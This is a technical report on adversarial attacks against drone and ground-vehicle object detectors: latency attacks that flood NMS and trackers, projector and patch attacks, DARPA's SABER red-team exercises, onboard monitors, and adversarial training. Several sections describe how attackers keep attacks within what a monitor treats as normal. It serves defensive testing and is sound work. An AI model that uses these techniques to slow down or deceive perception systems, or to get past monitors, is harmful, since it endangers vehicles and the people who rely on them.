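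They use a budget of 30 milliseconds per frame. NMS normally took 1.7 of 15.2 milliseconds, so by the formula above it had to become about 9.7 times slower to exceed the budget. The strongest version of the attack made NMS 18 times slower and exceeded the budget. The stealthiest made it 6.8 times slower, and the frame was ready with 6 milliseconds to spare. On this card, the only versions that made frames late also hid more than 60 percent of the real objects, which a human operator would probably notice. On YOLOv8s, a larger relative of the small drone's detector, even the strongest version stayed well within the budget because far fewer boxes reached NMS.

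Xia and colleagues adopt this budget for highly automated cars, but Gu and colleagues point out that the industry's automation levels don't set a single deadline for perception. The right deadline depends on speed, braking distance and the rest of the software.

A slower processor could easily remove the 6 milliseconds of slack. If every stage took 25 percent longer, a normal frame would take 19 milliseconds and a frame under the stealthiest attack would take exactly 30. Processors on small drones are usually much slower than that. On a processor half as fast as the RTX 3090, YOLOv5s would miss the budget even without an attack, so a team would have to choose a smaller detector or accept a later deadline. Groundswell's figures don't show how much slack would then remain.

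Multiplying the desktop times by a constant won't show whether an attack matters on the real device either. Xia and colleagues also tested an RTX 3080, which was faster than the RTX 3090 on a normal frame, at 10.5 milliseconds, but slower under the stealthiest attack, at 29.3 milliseconds. That is only 0.7 milliseconds below the limit, and the 5 to 10 percent variation they expect between graphics cards is enough to exceed it.

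All of these tests were digital. Xia and colleagues suggest delivering the pattern with a projector or a sticker on the camera lens, but they tried neither and did not test a field processor.

### The dispute over practicality

Monteuuis and colleagues (2025) make the sharpest criticism of this research in *Latency NMS Attacks*. They built EVADE, a framework for judging whether an attack is practical, and applied it to four attacks on NMS, including *Overload* and *Phantom Sponges*. The tests covered 15 YOLO models and 7 hardware platforms. They conclude that the attacks are "just fantasy" in their current form and do not produce the claimed delays.

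Their best evidence concerns whether attacks transfer. According to Gu and colleagues' discussion of the work, attacks made for one YOLO version or size did not work on another. Fixed patterns meant to work on any picture failed on a new set of pictures, even when both sets came from driving. An enemy therefore needs the exact model and a good idea of what the camera will see. Converting the model to another file format did not stop the attacks, though, and the attack in *Overload* also worked after the model was compressed to 8-bit numbers. A team therefore can't count on these routine deployment steps to protect a model on a drone.

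The conclusion about hardware is weaker because Monteuuis and colleagues did not time every attack on every platform. Instead, they fed NMS increasing numbers of made-up boxes on each platform, plotted the time it took, and compared this with the number of boxes each detector could produce. With NMS on the GPU, no detector could produce enough boxes to use up a budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds. With NMS on the CPU, YOLOv5 could produce enough boxes to make NMS take 2 seconds, while NMS for YOLOv8 stayed under 500 milliseconds.

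Those budgets are 3 to 15 times as long as the small drone's. An attack that adds 5 milliseconds is harmless by EVADE's standard but would make every frame on the small drone late. The tests also covered only one family of detectors and did not time the tracker. Monteuuis and colleagues compared the attacks by counting the boxes that leave NMS, although the running time of NMS depends on how many boxes enter it.

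Chen and colleagues found earlier that *Overload* could make a single image take ten times as long to process on a Jetson NX, the kind of increase that Monteuuis and colleagues say these attacks can't produce. The results may not contradict each other. Gu and colleagues say that the original evaluations did not state the settings that matter most, such as the confidence threshold, the limit on boxes entering NMS and the NMS software. Someone would have to repeat both tests with the same settings to find out.

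### Eight seconds from a projector

The largest reported delays come from a projector attack that EVADE did not test. Muller, Song and colleagues, in *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*, describe DetStorm, in which the attacker uses a camera to watch the scene and divides it into areas such as road, wall and car. Software picks a pattern prepared in advance for each kind of area, joins the patterns together, and projects the result. They filmed from a vehicle as it drove, turned and parked among the projections, then measured the time for detection, NMS and tracking on five processors:

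| Processor | Normal time | Average under attack | Longest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano | 0.13 s | 7.17 s | 8.1 s |
| Jetson TX2 | 0.11 s | 3.2 s | 6.05 s |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 0.062 s | 1.79 s | 3.0 s |
| RTX 3070 | 0.035 s | 0.175 s | 0.60 s |
| RTX 3080 | 0.013 s | 0.175 s | 0.56 s |

The widely quoted figure of 8.1 seconds is the longest delay on the weakest board, the Jetson Nano, which is older and much slower than the small drone's Orin Nano. Even without an attack, the Jetson Nano took 130 milliseconds, which exceeds the 100 milliseconds that Muller and colleagues treat as the safe limit for a car. They also acknowledge that the slowdown ratios are only approximate, because the normal times come from a public collection of driving video and not from the same streets with the projector off.

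Even so, the table shows the risk of relying on desktop tests. The Jetson Nano was 10 times slower than the RTX 3080 in normal use and, on average, 41 times slower under attack. Muller and colleagues attribute such differences largely to how efficiently each processor uses its memory.

Xia and colleagues provide a partial check, because they ran their own digital version of DetStorm on the RTX 3090. The attack sent 19,800 boxes to NMS and the frame took 41.1 milliseconds, far less than the 175 milliseconds Muller and colleagues report for the RTX 3080. Xia and colleagues did not time a tracker, but in Muller and colleagues' tests tracking took an average of only 42 percent of the total time under attack, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Software differences may account for much of the rest.

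According to Gu and colleagues, Monteuuis and colleagues left DetStorm out because its code was not public, although the DetStorm paper lists a public repository. Monteuuis and colleagues argue that DetStorm shares the weaknesses of *Phantom Sponges*. Monteuuis, who also worked on DetStorm, is in a good position to make that inference. The two studies agree on transfer. Muller and colleagues found that a pattern made for YOLOv5s did not slow even the other sizes of YOLOv5. In 63 percent of those attempts it hid real objects instead, so an attack that fails to slow a detector can still deceive it.

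Muller and colleagues also estimate that DetStorm needs at least half of the scene to project onto before the delay grows much. Their outdoor tests reached 8 metres. From 50 metres up, a drone camera with a 60-degree horizontal field of view covers about 2,500 square metres of ground, so an enemy would have to project a detailed pattern onto about 1,250 square metres, which is implausible.

For a ground vehicle, which is easier to target this way, a delay of well under a second can cause a failure. Muller and colleagues tested Autoware, a complete set of self-driving software, with several delays at a simulated junction blocked by a stopped car. Every delay of 0.27 seconds or more caused a failure. In clear weather, the lidar detected the car at the last moment and the vehicle braked dangerously hard. In rain, the vehicle crashed. This was one scenario at one junction, so 0.27 seconds isn't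 a general limit.

The small drone faces a smaller risk than the headline delays suggest. An enemy who has recovered its model's weights is unlikely to freeze it for seconds with phantom boxes alone, but might delay each frame by a few milliseconds, and the drone has only 3 milliseconds to spare. No published test shows whether such a delay would occur on the drone's board with its software.

### DARPA's field exercises

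DARPA, the US military's research agency, says in the description of its SABER programme that attacks on AI have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings, so the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". Researchers have fooled commercial drones in flight with a printed umbrella, but that does not show that an attack would work during a mission on a military system with several sensors and an operator who can step in.

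*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes a program that funds a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous vehicles in realistic exercises. In the first planned exercise, an uncrewed ground vehicle drives across country to a goal, and the red team tries to reduce its average speed. In the second, a drone flies a reconnaissance or strike mission without direct human control, and the red team tries to make the mission fail. The red team can combine physical tricks, attacks on the model, computer intrusion and electronic warfare, as long as the effect is on the AI.

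Speed and mission failure can be used to measure the effects of latency attacks as well as deceptive ones. If a ground vehicle slows down because its perception is late, its average speed falls, even if every object it reported was real. These measures don't show the cause, however, so a defender would still need timings from inside the vehicle to decide what to fix.

The programme scores the red team with this formula:

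*R* = 1/(*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*꜀*C*)

*P* is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack on a standard scale, and the weights *θ* add up to one. A higher *R* means a more effective red team. Suppose the weights are equal, the attack cuts the vehicle's speed to 40 percent of normal, and *T* and *C* are 0.5 and 0.3. Then *R* is 2.5. If the team later produces the same attack faster and *T* falls to 0.2, *R* rises to 3.3.

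That is an increase of a third with no extra harm to the vehicle. The programme's final goal is an increase of 40 percent over the first experiment, so most of that increase could come from attacks that take less time and fewer resources. An attack that takes an afternoon to prepare is more dangerous than one that takes a month, but anyone using SABER's results to judge a vehicle needs to see *P* separately. For the drone, the presentation lists the mission failure rate as the figure under attack. If *P* used that rate, a red team that caused more failures would score lower, so the formula makes sense only if *P* compares success rates.

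Each exercise lasts nine months, with experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that each experiment takes at least seven days and that the red team's knowledge of the system will range from complete to almost none. It tells bidders to assume small models on graphics processors, which is close to the small drone's design. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said earlier work had been "overly focused on the model", when an enemy can also attack the surroundings, sensors and data links.

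No results from either exercise appear to be public as of early December 2026. The software company Kitware (2026) announced in May that it had won a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in the field tests. If the contract coincides with the programme's planned 24 months, which begin with four months of preparation, the first ground-vehicle experiment fell around autumn 2026 and the drone exercise will start in mid-2027. Outsiders may never see the full results, because participants need a secret clearance to attend the exercises and DARPA's approval to publish. Improving the defences is outside the programme's scope.

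### A test procedure for the team

The team with the small drone can't wait for SABER, but it can run a modest version of the same test, starting by working out the deadline. For a reconnaissance drone, the deadline depends on how much position error the map can tolerate and on the software's rule for discarding frames. For a ground vehicle, it depends on stopping distance. A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second that sees an obstacle 30 metres away and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. It covers the other 20 metres in 2 seconds, which is the time available for everything between the camera and the brakes.

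**Field conditions.** The team should test with the board, power setting, camera, model file and software versions that will be used in flight, while the mapping, steering and radio software is running. It should keep the board in its closed housing, let the temperature settle before timing anything, and repeat the test at the hottest and coldest temperatures it expects. Locking the chip at its highest clock speed would hide the slowdown caused by heat.

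A model modified to run faster can be slower than the original under attack. When Muller and colleagues converted YOLOv5s to 8-bit numbers and accelerated it, the whole process became 7.6 percent faster on normal video but 8.1 percent slower than the original under DetStorm. The test therefore has to be repeated after each software update. Gu and colleagues cite EVADE's findings as one reason they took every measurement for *TrackFlood* on the target board.

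**Normal inputs.** Each attacked recording needs a matching recording without the attack, made at the same place and height and in the same light. The team should add ordinary crowded scenes, such as a full car park, to learn how slow the drone can be when nobody is attacking it. It has to choose all of these before it sees the attack results, because picking the normal recordings afterwards would let it get almost any amplification factor it wanted.

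EVADE's method is useful here because it doesn't require an attack. The team feeds NMS increasing numbers of made-up boxes, up to the 8,400 that the detector can produce, and records the number at which the frame misses its deadline. It then does the same for the tracker, using made-up detections that appear and vanish over many frames because the track pool takes time to fill. If the device meets its deadline with NMS and the tracker both at maximum load, phantom objects can't make it late under those conditions. If it fails at 3,000 boxes, the team has to find out whether a real pattern can produce that many.

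To find out whether an attack works through the camera, the team can print or project published patterns and film them from the drone. It should test in several kinds of light and assume that the enemy has the model's weights. In a digital test of one Groundswell pattern, moderately darkening the picture cut the number of boxes entering NMS from about 15,500 to 6,100. When Xia and colleagues allowed for changing brightness while computing the pattern, the darkened picture still produced about 9,600 boxes. A single test at noon could therefore overstate or understate the threat.

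**Measurements to record.** The team should record the longest frame time, the greatest tardiness, the longest run of late frames, the number of frames dropped, the power draw, and how long the drone takes to recover after the pattern leaves view. The average and 99th-percentile frame times are not enough because they don't show whether late frames come together. At 30 frames per second, the slowest 1 percent is 18 frames a minute. If these are spread out, they will hardly affect the drone, but if they come together, they can trigger a fallback that needs ten late frames in a row.

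For late frames, the difference between the two rates is more informative than the ratio. A rise from 0.01 to 0.1 percent is tenfold but adds fewer than 2 late frames a minute, while a rise from 10 to 30 percent is only threefold but adds 360. Timing one picture a thousand times shows how much the board's speed varies, but it tests only one picture, so the team needs many different recordings.

**Mission outcome.** Finally, the team has to fly the full mission with the drone's fallback switched on, using the same route and vehicles each time and running the attack on only some of the flights. It counts how many vehicles the drone located correctly, how many it reported that weren't there, and how often it turned back early. Before flying, the team can insert the measured delays into a simulator, as Muller and colleagues did with Autoware, to find the situations where delays do the most harm,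 and then use its flights to test those. It will need more flights than it might expect, because ten attacked flights without a failure are still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 26 percent, and thirty with a rate of up to about 10 percent.

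## Detecting an attack with only what the device can see

In a field test, the team can check the drone's reports against the known position of every truck, but in flight the drone has no such reference. If a patch hides a truck, the detector's output is the same as for an empty field. If a pattern causes the detector to report a truck that isn't there, the false box has a position, a label and a score like any other. A latency attack, which slows the detector down, can leave every box correct. An onboard monitor therefore has to look for side effects, such as conflicting readings from two sensors or a track that ends for no visible reason.

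A person looking at the image would often notice the deception. The philosopher David Danks, writing in IEEE Spectrum, recommends keeping people in the loop for this reason, but doubts that it will work for surveillance. Designers increasingly put part of the processing on the sensor, which may pass on its results and discard the original image. Even if the image is kept, there may be no time for a person to look at it.

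The drone can at least save video for an analyst to review after the flight. If a compressed frame takes 100 kilobytes, an hour of video at 30 frames per second takes 10.8 GB, which fits on an ordinary memory card. Saving only the frames around each alarm would take far less space, but a truck that the detector misses may raise no alarm, and the drone would then discard the frames showing it. Saving one frame per second regardless of what the detector reports takes 360 MB an hour, and the analyst could still find the truck.

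### 108 false alarms an hour

At 30 frames per second, a monitor that checks every frame makes 108,000 decisions an hour. If it wrongly flags 0.1 percent of normal frames, it raises 108 false alarms an hour, or nearly two a minute.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how rare attacks are. If *p* is the share of frames under attack, *d* the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate on normal frames, then:

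share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose one frame in 10,000 is under attack and the monitor catches 95 percent of those. In an hour it catches about 10 attacked frames and raises 108 false alarms, so about 9 percent of its alarms are real. Catching every attacked frame would barely change this figure, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent would raise it to 49 percent. When attacks are rare, lowering the false-alarm rate matters much more than slightly raising the detection rate.

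Attacked frames usually come in runs. A pattern that stays in view for 5 seconds affects 150 frames, so if one frame in 10,000 is attacked, an attack occurs about every 14 hours. In that time the crew would get about 1,500 scattered false alarms and one dense burst of real ones. Attacks are therefore much easier to detect with a monitor that can recognise a burst than with one that checks each frame alone.

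### What each signal misses

| Signal | Attack that can trigger it | What it misses | Harmless causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between sensors | A patch that fools only the camera | A decoy that looks right to both | Darkness, distance, poor alignment |
| Inconsistency over time | A patch that hides a truck already being tracked | A truck hidden from the first frame | A brief detector error, a sharp turn |
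| Unfamiliar input | A patch with odd colours or texture | A pattern that resembles a normal object | Snow, new terrain |
| Activation patterns | A patch that strongly excites the network | An attack designed to keep activations normal | Unusual real textures |
| Timing | Phantom boxes or tracks | Deception that adds no work | Heat, other programs |
| Energy use | A long overload | Short attacks and most deception | Radio use, other programs |
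| Counts inside the tracker | Phantom tracks | One hidden truck, or an overload confined to NMS | A crowded scene |

A good dummy truck can evade all seven. It is a solid object that stays in one place, so the software handles it like a real truck.

### Comparing two sensors or two models

A single deceptive pattern is unlikely to fool two sensors that work on different physical principles, so disagreement between them can indicate an attack, but they also disagree when there is no attack. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) examines 318 paired colour and thermal videos of flying drones. According to the labels, the drone is visible only in the thermal image in 4.6 percent of frames and only in the colour image in 0.26 percent. At 30 frames per second, an alarm on every disagreement would flag about 5,200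 frames an hour, even if both detectors were perfect.

The imbalance could still help detect decoys. A printed picture of a vehicle, or a dummy with no warm engine, may appear in colour but not in thermal. An alarm for that rarer kind of disagreement would flag about 280 frames an hour. A patch that hides a truck from the colour camera causes the more common kind, where an object appears in thermal but not in colour, so it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreements. A team would need its own rates for trucks, which may differ a lot from those for drones.

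Disagreement also doesn't show which sensor is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests checking consistency over time when readings from a single moment can't settle the question. In its tests, attacks on the camera did much more harm than attacks on the radar, which is a reason to trust the radar when the two disagree, but only for the attacks tested. Such monitoring would add delay, which the paper leaves to later work.

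The small drone has one camera, so it would have to compare two models on the same picture. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, paired an object detector with a segmentation model, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. They count an object as consistent if both models put it in about the same place and give it the same label. If the models report *N*₁ and *N*₂ objects and *c* of them match, their consistency score simplifies to:

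*C* = 2*c*/(*N*₁ + *N*₂)

If one model detects ten objects, the other detects eight, and six match, *C* is 0.67. On clean driving pictures, *C* averaged 0.91 for one pair of models, and an attack on either model alone cut it to 0.1 or less. For the best pairs, *C* was lower on an attacked picture than on a clean one 99.9 percent of the time. The networks in these pairs were similar, so an attack on one also worked on the other, but it produced different false objects in each, and the outputs no longer matched.

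This is not yet a usable alarm for the drone. The pair of models ran at 20 frames per second and needed 350 MB for its weights. With 1,000 clean pictures, even a monitor that flagged none of them could have an actual false-alarm rate of up to 0.3 percent, or 324 alarms an hour. The score is also better suited to attacks that disrupt the whole picture than to a patch on one truck. If the segmentation model finds 20 vehicles and the detector misses one of them, *C* is 38/39, or 0.97, which is higher than the average for clean pictures. Chen and colleagues did detect a printed patch aimed at traffic signs, but that is easier when the picture contains few other objects.

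A ground vehicle with several cameras can compare the areas where their views overlap. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) trained a network to do this with three cameras and two successive frames. It labels each moment as normal or as one of three attacks: blur caused by sound waves, electromagnetic interference, or ghost objects added to the image. They tested it only in a driving simulator, and it may not recognise attacks it wasn't trained on.

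### Objects that vanish too suddenly

A truck that drives behind trees usually disappears from the picture gradually, whereas one hidden by a patch tends to vanish all at once, often after the detector has tracked it from farther away. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) bases an alarm on this difference. The software predicts where each tracked object should appear next. If an object vanishes without first shrinking, the software checks the predicted position for three frames and raises an alarm if the detector doesn't find the object again.

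The test used a printed patch on a stop sign and a camera on an approaching vehicle. The patch had no effect beyond 12 metres. It defeated the undefended detector in 78 percent of frames between 12 and 8 metres, and in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. The alarm worked because the detector had already tracked the sign from a distance. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, the check added about 3 percent to the detector's running time. If the small drone's detector takes 25 milliseconds, that would add 0.75 milliseconds.

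The alarm activates a heavier defence that uses several varied detectors. With both running, the patch succeeded in 3.3 percent of frames when the alarm waited one frame, 5.8 percent when it waited three, and 7.9 percent when it waited five. Wu and colleagues chose three because, with a wait of one frame, the alarm went off almost every time the detector briefly lost an object. These figures don't measure how many false alarms to expect in an hour of ordinary driving.

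The method can't detect an attack on an object that the detector has never tracked, and it doesn't address attacks that make the detector report objects that aren't there. If a patch already hides a truck when it enters the picture, the detector never starts a track that could break off. Slow processing also weakens the check. In simulated driving at 40 km/h, the vehicle missed more stop signs when its detector ran only 5 to 10 times per second, because the software had too few sightings. An enemy who slows the detector may therefore also make deception harder to notice.

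### Searching for the patch

Another approach is to search each picture for a region that looks wrong. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) divides the picture into chunks and measures how strongly the pixel values in each chunk depend on those in neighbouring chunks. Patches stand out on this measure. The software simplifies the most unusual chunks before passing the picture to the detector.

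In tests on the Orin Nano, the small drone's type of board, the search took 1.38 seconds to check one picture for person detection. In that time, the camera records about 42 frames and the drone flies 28 metres. The larger Jetson Orin took 0.78 seconds. The search runs on the main processor and the detector runs on the graphics processor, so the search could check an occasional frame in the background, but any warning on the small drone would come more than a second late.

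On one set of pictures, the search raised the person detector's score from 14.28 to 92.86 percent. These percentages match 2 and 13 out of 14, so the test may have been very small. The published algorithm treats a fixed share of chunks as suspicious in every picture, so it cleans pictures but doesn't report whether a picture was attacked.

*SpaNN* (2025) does give an alarm. It measures how strongly each part of a picture activates the network, and tries many cut-off levels for what counts as strong. Its accuracy was about 97 percent whether the attack used one, two or four patches, while a competing method's accuracy fell from 98 percent with one patch to 58 percent with four. Accuracy alone doesn't show how the errors divide between misses and false alarms. *SpaNN* describes its false-alarm rate as very low, but a rate of 3 percent would mean more than 3,000 false alarms an hour on the drone.

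Activation patterns can also reveal some latency attacks. The survey by Gu and colleagues describes a monitor that measures the share of a network's activations that are zero, which falls when an attacker tries to maximise the network's energy use. This monitor would probably not help the small drone much, because phantom boxes add work after the network has finished.

### Counting tracks instead of milliseconds

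Timing each frame does not work well for detecting latency attacks, because normal times vary too much. *Project SCOUT* (2026) timed 100 frames on a drone with a Jetson Orin NX. NMS and tracking took varying amounts of time, up to 10.8 milliseconds, and the whole sequence averaged 20.8 milliseconds. An attack that added 5 milliseconds could easily pass for normal variation.

Heat and other programs also slow a device, and each type of board would need its own time limit. Monitoring energy use has the same weaknesses. It is probably most useful on an unattended sensor that does the same small task every minute, where any sustained increase would stand out.

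TrackShield, the tracker defence by Gu and colleagues, avoids these problems by monitoring counts and ratios, which stay the same when the chip gets hot. It computes six values for each frame:

- the number of tracks in the pool
- the change in that number since the previous frame
- the number of detections that match no track and could start a new one
- the number of tracks multiplied by the number of detections, as a rough measure of matching work
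- the share of tracks that find a matching detection
- the share of detections that find a matching track

For each value, the monitor keeps a running average, in which the newest frame has a weight of 2 percent, and an estimate of the normal spread. It bases the spread on the median distance from the median over up to 120 recent normal frames, because a single odd frame hardly changes a median. It then computes how unusual the new value is:

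*z* = (new value − running average)/normal spread

The monitor adds up the *z* values, counting only increases in the four counts and only decreases in the two ratios. It limits each *z* to 12 and gives the last ratio half weight. If the total exceeds a threshold, 6 by default, the monitor flags the frame. If it flags three of the last five frames, it treats this as a sustained anomaly.

Suppose a scene normally has 20 tracks and 20 detections, with a normal spread of 2.5 for the number of tracks, 1 for its change, 1 for unmatched detections and 50 for matching work. These are the totals, leaving out the ratios, when four real people walk into view and when an attack adds four phantom tracks in every frame:

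| Frame | Four people arrive | Four new phantoms every frame |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 9.1 (vote) | 13.1 (vote) |
| 3 | 5.1 | 16.6 (vote) |
| 4 | 5.1 | 20.2 (vote) |

The people cause one vote, and the monitor then returns to normal. The attack reaches three votes in the fourth frame, about 0.13 seconds after it begins.

Gu and colleagues ran the monitor on 400 frames of pedestrian video, with these results:

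| Threshold | Clean frames with a response | Attacked frames with a response |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.8% | 94.8% |
| 6 | 5.2% | 94.8% |
| 8 | 0.5% | 91.8% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 91.2% |

As an alarm, 8 looks better than the default of 6, since it responds to a tenth as many clean frames and misses only 3 percent more of the attacked ones. But 0.5 percent of 400 frames is just two frames, too few to estimate an hourly rate. The attack could also change the image by any amount.

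The result for a threshold of 4 points instead to a problem with the monitor's response to a sustained anomaly, which includes deleting new tracks. A real person whose track was just deleted appears as an unmatched detection in the next frame, which probably keeps the alarm going. In a separate test with brand-new tracks spared and the deletion rule relaxed, tracking accuracy on clean video returned almost to normal. A team should therefore test a monitor with its response switched on, since the response can change the values the monitor measures.

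The complete defence, including its limits on tracking work, adds about 1 millisecond per frame on a Jetson AGX Orin. That is a third of the small drone's slack, and the drone's slower board would probably take longer. The six values don't cover boxes that NMS removes before they reach the tracker, so the team should count the boxes entering NMS as well.

### What voting gains and costs

If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, voting would almost eliminate them. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per frame, the chance of three false alarms in a given group of five frames is about one in 100 million, so the drone would have one false alarm roughly every 900 hours.

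In practice, false alarms cluster because successive frames are so alike. If the 108 false alarms an hour come in runs of about ten, about 11 runs an hour will pass the vote. That is a great improvement on 108, but still far more than one in 900 hours. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026) gives an example involving false satellite-navigation signals. Its detector confirms an alarm only after the warning persists, yet it still gave several false alarms in one long recording, while a more conventional detector gave none.

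Voting improves a good detector but makes a poor one worse. If the monitor catches 95 percent of attacked frames independently, at least three out of five will trigger it 99.9 percent of the time. If it catches 30 percent, that figure falls to 16 percent. Voting also takes time, because three votes need at least three frames, or 0.1 seconds, in which the drone flies 2 metres. This delay hardly matters for a map but may matter for a vehicle about to brake.

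An attack that affects only some frames may never produce enough votes to be detected. In the *Overload* tests, altering a quarter of the frames more than tripled the average processing time, but one frame in four can never produce three votes out of five. TrackShield partly covers this gap with a milder response to a single unusual frame. A team could also add a second vote over a longer period, such as 20 votes in 100 frames.

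### Enemies who know about the monitor

An attacker who knows how a monitor works can try to stay within what it treats as normal. Xie and colleagues did this with their umbrella attack on drones that follow people. One monitor, which checks whether the tracked box moves the way a pedestrian would, flagged 60.7 percent of the original attacks. It flagged only 2.8 percent after they redesigned the pattern to keep the movement plausible, a change that weakened the attack only slightly. Another monitor, which compares the tracker's output with a separate detector and a model of body posture, flagged 52.4 percent of the redesigned attacks, but also 66.3 percent of cases in which the person opened an ordinary umbrella.

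The comparison between two models withstood attack better. Chen and colleagues designed an attack to fool both of their models while making the outputs agree. The attack raised the consistency score to only 0.52, and the monitor still ranked attacked pictures below clean ones 95 percent of the time. Making two networks produce the same false objects seems harder than making one false object move plausibly. But the 95 percent figure measures only how well the monitor ranks pictures, and the share of attacks caught at a tolerable false-alarm rate could be much lower.

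An enemy can also change conditions so slowly that the monitor classifies each step as normal. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) measured this for false satellite signals that gradually shift a simulated drone's position. The onboard monitor detected every attack that shifted the position by 1 centimetre per second or more. At 0.5 and 0.25 centimetres per second, it detected one run in ten, the same as its false-alarm rate on clean runs. A shift of 0.5 centimetres per second adds up to 3 metres in ten minutes, more than the position error that Scaleout reports for its drone.

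TrackShield's running average has a similar weakness. It moves 95 percent of the way to a new level in about 5 seconds, so a load that rises slowly enough would never trigger a vote. To limit this, TrackShield leaves a frame out of the average if the frame's total exceeds the threshold or if a fixed cap on tracking work cut something off. The enemy can therefore raise the average only up to the caps.

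With that safeguard, however, if the drone flies from open fields into a town and the total stays above the threshold, the average never adapts and the alarm never stops. The team needs a rule for resetting the average, or separate averages recorded over different kinds of terrain. The survey by Gu and colleagues found no defence that anyone had tested against a latency attacker who adapts to it, so TrackShield's detection rates are a best case.

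### Fog, damage or a crowd

*Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones* (2026), which tested an intrusion detector on two small onboard computers, warns that sensor noise and changing surroundings may increase false detections. A single signal rarely shows whether the cause is an enemy or the weather, but several together can narrow it down. This is a rough guide, which a team should check against its own recordings:

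| Frame time | Tracks in the pool | Share of detections that match a track | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | Normal | Normal | Heat, another program, or too many boxes in NMS |
| Longer | More | Steady | A crowded scene |
| Longer | More | Lower | Phantom tracks |
| Normal | Slowly fewer | Steady | Fog, dusk or a dirty lens |

The match ratios distinguish a crowd from an attack because real objects usually reappear in the next frame close to where the tracker expects them. In the TrackShield tests, the median share of detections that matched was 0.55 on clean video and 0.25 under attack. However, a crowd of people who keep passing in front of one another could also lower the ratio.

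Independent sensors can help identify damage. *Unsupervised Maneuver-Aware Acoustic Fault Detection for Autonomous Drones* (2026) describes a model that detects mechanical faults from sound and runs on an Orin Nano. The model takes about 20 milliseconds to process every 2 seconds of sound, or 1 percent of the time. But it uses the graphics processor, and the small drone has 3 milliseconds of slack, so the model could make a frame late every 2 seconds unless the software gives the detector priority. The drone would also need a microphone.

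Moving the camera uses fewer resources. When the drone turns, dirt or a crack on the lens stays in the same part of the picture, while a pattern on the ground moves with the ground. A change of height or angle may also stop a printed pattern from working, so that the model detects a truck it had missed, whereas fog usually affects the new view as well.

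## Hardening the model and cleaning its inputs

An alarm can warn of an attack, but it doesn't recover a truck that a patch has hidden. To do that, the team has to prepare the drone before it leaves, either by retraining the detector or by adding a step that cleans each picture before detection. Retraining leaves the network the same size and speed, so its main drawback in flight is lower accuracy. Cleaning takes time on every frame, and the small drone has only about 3 milliseconds to spare.

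### Training on attacked pictures

In adversarial training, developers attack the model while they train it, so that it learns to give correct answers on attacked pictures. They look for the weights *θ* that solve this problem:

min over *θ* of E[ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ]

Here *x* is a training picture, *y* is its correct labels, and *f* is the detector. The loss *L* measures how wrong the detector's output is, *δ* is a change to the picture, *ε* is the largest change allowed, and E is the average over all training pictures. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the change that makes the output most wrong. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss on those worst cases. Finding the true maximum is impractical for a large network, so developers approximate it with a few search steps. The search slows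 training but adds no computation in flight.

The detector learns to resist changes like those in its training. A printed patch can use any colours, so it usually changes pixels by more than the small per-pixel limit *ε*.

Winter and colleagues tested how much the choice of training attack matters. They retrained YOLOv3 on different sets of pictures and measured its mean average precision:

| Training pictures | Clean pictures | Feature-distorting attack | Strong mislabelling attack | Phantom boxes |
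|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 | 63.9 |
| Feature-distorting attack | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 | 65.4 |
| Strong mislabelling attack | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 | 64.7 |
| 75% feature-distorting, 25% mislabelling | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 | 67.4 |

Training on the mixture lowered the score on clean pictures by 2.8 points and raised the score against the feature-distorting attack by about 60. Training on a mild attack gave much less protection. A detector trained on a weak version of the mislabelling attack scored only 36.9 against the feature-distorting one. Diluting the training set with clean pictures also lost more than it gained. In one case, reducing the share of attacked pictures from 100 to 25 percent raised the score on clean pictures by about 2 points but cut the score against the feature-distorting attack from 53 to 23.

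Whether hardening is worthwhile depends on how often the drone is under attack. If hardening lowers the score by *a* points on clean frames and raises it by *b* points on attacked ones, the average score rises when the share of attacked frames exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*). For the mixture and the feature-distorting attack, the threshold is 2.8/(2.8 + 60.6), or about 4 percent. This is a rough guide, because precision scores don't average exactly.

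The tests probably overstate how well the method works. Winter and colleagues used the same family of attacks for training and testing. They report no attacks redesigned to beat the hardened detectors, and they did not test patches. The detector trained on strong mislabelling attacks scored higher on mildly attacked pictures (70.0) than on clean ones (68.7), which suggests that it had partly learned what those attacks look like.

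Some of the benefit came without training on attacked pictures. Further training on clean pictures from the same collection as the test pictures raised the score against a mild mislabelling attack from 22.0 to 48.7, without lowering the score on clean pictures. The team should therefore start by training on its own overhead pictures of vehicles, taken at the height and over the terrain where the drone will fly.

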